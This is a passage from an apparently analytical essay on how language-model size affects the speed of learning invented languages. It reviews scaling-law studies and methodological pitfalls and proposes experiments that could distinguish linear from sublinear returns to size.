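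Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, made a similar comparison for ordinary benchmarks, using pre-training compute instead of size. They fitted S-shaped curves to scores from about 7,000 models, with each curve meant to lie above 98% of the scores at each level of compute. On four of six benchmarks, curves fitted to one period's models still lay above between 96% and 100% of the next period's scores. On hard mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve, so methods had improved at a given level of compute. Nobody has drawn such curves for learning a new language.

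Languages of known complexity would show how far each model is from the minimum. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) explains the principle of minimum description length, which favours the grammar that minimises the sum of its own length in bits and the length of the text when compressed with it. Researchers can calculate the description length of an invented language in advance. If the language has 1,000 words, each made of five random letters from an alphabet of 20, its dictionary takes about 22,000 bits. A model that needs a million words of text to learn the dictionary picks up about 0.02 bits of it per word.

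On the steep view, a model ten times larger should learn at least ten times as many bits per word until the number of words it needs gets close to the minimum of 2,300. On the sublinear view, it should fall short of that even when it is far from the minimum. In the first two rows of the predictions table, the largest model still needs over 500 times the minimum, so the language itself couldn't be limiting it.

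These languages also let researchers check whether a model has learned the rule or only something close to it. *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2023) uses languages such as one in which every sentence is a run of a's followed by an equal number of b's. A model scores 2 if it learns from 500 sentences and handles 2,000 longer ones, and 4 if it learns from 250 and handles 4,000. The longer sentences matter because, in earlier work the paper cites, networks trained on runs of up to 100 a's accepted wrong sentences by the time the runs reached 256. The paper compares network designs and training methods, so it doesn't measure returns to size.

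People could also take the models' reasoning test and then learn the same language, perhaps with 100 words instead of 1,000. To predict their results, we need to know how much compute corresponds to a given difference between people. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* equates ten times the effective compute with about one human standard deviation, "with big error bars", based partly on exam results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If all the extra compute goes into larger models trained on proportionally more text, the models become about 3.2 times larger. People one standard deviation apart in reasoning should then differ 3.2-fold in learning speed if returns to size are linear, or 1.4-fold if the elasticity is 0.3.

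Human aptitude data gave a rough estimate of only a 12% difference, but those data came from selected students. With 200 people across the full range of ability, a correlation of 0.5 between reasoning and learning speed would have a 95% confidence interval of 0.39 to 0.60. The experiment would also show whether one scale works for both people and models. If a model needs 100 times as many words as a person with the same reasoning score, reasoning scores are a poor guide to learning speed.

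Another proposal is to compare how much more IQ people need, and how much more compute models need, to go from failing test questions to passing them. It comes from the forum argument that a tenfold increase in compute is worth about 50 IQ points. People's chance of answering a typical question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points, while AI benchmark scores make the same rise over roughly a tenfold increase in effective compute. But the rise takes from 25 to more than 70 IQ points depending on the question, and from half an order of magnitude to two orders of magnitude of compute depending on the benchmark, so a tenfold increase could be worth anywhere from 12 to 140 IQ points. A proper test would give the same unpublished questions to both groups and measure the rise for each question separately, because scores rise more gradually on a test that mixes easy and hard questions.

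Raising a model's success rate on a question from 10% to 90% multiplies its odds of success by 81. If returns are linear, meaning that the odds rise in proportion to model size, this takes an 81-fold increase in size. If the elasticity is 0.3, it takes about a 2.3-million-fold increase. So if returns are linear, most questions should go from failed to passed within a 100-fold increase in size, and if returns are sublinear, they should need a far larger one. Results on existing benchmarks do change that quickly, but across successive generations of models, which also had better methods.

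The closest published comparison is Frank's word-learning study. Its exponents imply that a child's experience has to grow about 1.44-fold for the chance of saying a word to go from 10% to 90%, while a GPT-2 model's has to grow 81-fold. But these are returns to exposure rather than intelligence, so researchers would still have to run the proposed test with models of different sizes.

Any comparison with people also needs a measure of ability with a true zero. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) proposes one based on problems such as continuing the sequence Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro. The rule is to list Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy. A problem's difficulty is the number of bits needed to state the rule, given the sequence, plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps needed to apply it. Across twelve models, success fell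 as difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79.

Even on this scale, ability can be measured in bits or in the size of the search, which doubles with each extra bit. A model that can solve 110-bit problems instead of 100-bit ones is 10% more able in bits, but can handle a search 1,024 times as large. An elasticity based on model size avoids having to choose between these units.

### Was every size tuned equally well?

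Small models are harder to train well, which can make the returns to size look too steep. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried many combinations of training settings on models of 4 million to 268 million parameters. They couldn't see a scaling law when they used only 4 or 16 combinations for each size. They could see one with 64, and their fit was accurate with 256.

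At 4 million parameters, only about 8% of combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28% at 134 million. Four random tries would include a good combination 28% of the time for the smaller model and 73% of the time for the larger one, so giving every size the same few tries favours the larger models.

If poor tuning doubles the number of words that the smallest model needs, the measured elasticity rises by 0.1 over a thousandfold range of sizes, but by 0.46 over a 4.5-fold range, which would turn 0.3 into 0.76. Tuning small models takes little compute. On the same lessons, 256 runs of a 100-million-parameter model use about a quarter as much compute as one run of a 100-billion-parameter model. Researchers should choose the settings on a practice language, so that no model gets extra exposure to the test language.

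### Had the models met the language before?

Larger models probably remember more of what they have read, so earlier exposure to a language would also make the returns look steeper. Jeong and colleagues searched the training text of OLMo 2 for thousands of short sequences from the constructed languages they tested. Among languages with borrowed vocabularies, those that appeared more often had higher translation scores, with correlations of 0.73 in one direction and 0.56 in the other. They found no such pattern among languages with invented vocabularies.

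A language invented after training avoids this problem only until somebody publishes it, because later models may then train on it. For each generation of models, the program would have to produce a new language with the same number of words and equally complex rules.

### Does the slope survive a change of metric?

The exposure needed to reach a fixed level of performance depends less on the choice of metric than a score does. A model reaches a loss of 2 when one divided by its loss reaches 0.5, so both measures give the same elasticity for exposure. But a score can grow linearly on one metric and exponentially on another. On Ho and colleagues' capability index, the best models improved by a steady 0.55 units a year, which becomes 7.6-fold growth every year when their formula converts the index into time horizons.

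Different tests can still give different slopes when they measure different skills. A test of individual words depends mostly on vocabulary, while a test of perfect sentences depends more on grammar. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that scaling trends on one task can change dramatically with the format of the questions or the number of possible answers, even when the training text is the same. Researchers should therefore calculate the elasticity for several tests and several target scores. If it is 0.3 on all of them, the result doesn't depend on the choice of test.

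How researchers count parameters can also change the slope, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed for the 2022 law. Using a wide range of model sizes reduces this problem. Suppose the table of token representations holds 50 million of the smallest model's 100 million parameters, and 1 billion of the largest model's 100 billion. Leaving these tables out of the count lowers an elasticity of 0.30 to 0.27.

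### Does the curve predict a larger model?

A curve that fits the data well may be wrong about larger models. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that a formula with three extra adjustable numbers will automatically fit its own data better, so researchers should judge it by its predictions outside the fitted range. For the central experiment, they could fit the curve to models of up to 10 billion parameters and publish a prediction for the 100-billion-parameter model before teaching it.

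In particle physics, for example, *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to small training runs and used it to predict the loss of five larger models, the largest of which used 113 times as much compute as any run in the fit. All five predictions were within 1%.

A 1% error in predicted loss can correspond to a large error in the amount of text needed. For Chinchilla, 1% of the loss is about 0.02, and more text could lower the loss by only 0.16. Changing that 0.16 by 0.02 is equivalent to changing the amount of text by a factor of about 1.5. The prediction to check is therefore the number of words the largest model needs.

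A held-out model can also help decide whether returns level off. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) fitted formulas with and without a floor to smaller training runs of models that match images with text. The formula with a floor consistently predicted the larger runs better. Leaving out the floor can seriously distort the exponent, as *From Approximation to Emergence* also warns. In the earlier example with a minimum exposure of 1 million words, the part above the minimum shrank in direct proportion to size. A plain power law fitted between the smallest and largest of those learners would give an exponent of 0.65 instead of 1. With an invented language, researchers can calculate the minimum and put it into the formula.

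Even a correct formula becomes unreliable far beyond the data it was fitted to. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to separate samples of their small training runs. The curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes, because their estimates of the floor varied widely. Zhang and colleagues compared periods only at levels of compute that both periods covered, so their benchmark curves don't show how capabilities behave far beyond the data either.

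Researchers should leave a language out of the fit, as well as a model. *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested scaling laws on data sets that weren't used to fit them, and concluded that a low fitting error isn't enough to make a law reliable. An elasticity measured on four invented languages should likewise predict the result for a fifth.

### How the published results measure up

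By these standards, the existing evidence on size and language learning is weak:

| Experiment | Range of sizes in one family | Exposure to a fixed level | Language new to the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed languages (Jeong and colleagues) | 4.5-fold | Yes | Uncertain |
| Altered English (Jia and colleagues) | 28-fold | No | Only partly |
| Speech to children (Feng and Frank) | 6.6-fold | Within a factor of two | Yes |
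| Artificial grammars (Petty and colleagues) | 12-fold | No | Yes |
| Scarce web text (Kim and colleagues) | 9-fold | Estimated from fitted curves | Yes |

The experiments with constructed languages come closest to the central experiment, but they include only one training run per model size. The 2022 scaling law covers a much wider range of sizes, from 44 million to 16 billion parameters, but it describes models learning general text from scratch. It is unknown how well it applies to learning a new language.

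The steep results are no stronger, because the artificial-grammar result comes from a single increase in size and the Python result depends on earlier training in English.

### What should change people's minds

Two results would count against sublinear returns. One is that a model 100 times larger than another needs at most a hundredth as many words to learn the same amount of a language, provided that every model started with almost no knowledge of it and every size was well tuned. The other is a threshold, where small models fail in run after run however long the lessons last, while slightly larger ones succeed.

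It would count against steep returns if the elasticity stays below about 0.5 over a thousandfold range while the largest model still needs hundreds of times the minimum exposure. If the largest models are already close to the minimum, a flat curve there wouldn't count against steep returns, and researchers should repeat the test with a more complex language. Both views allow for a sudden rise in the share of perfect translations, so it wouldn't favor either.

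An elasticity of 0.7 would be harder to interpret. The returns would be sublinear by definition, but a model 1,000 times larger would learn about 126 times as fast. People who care about the shape of the curve would interpret this result differently from people who care about how fast the largest models learn.
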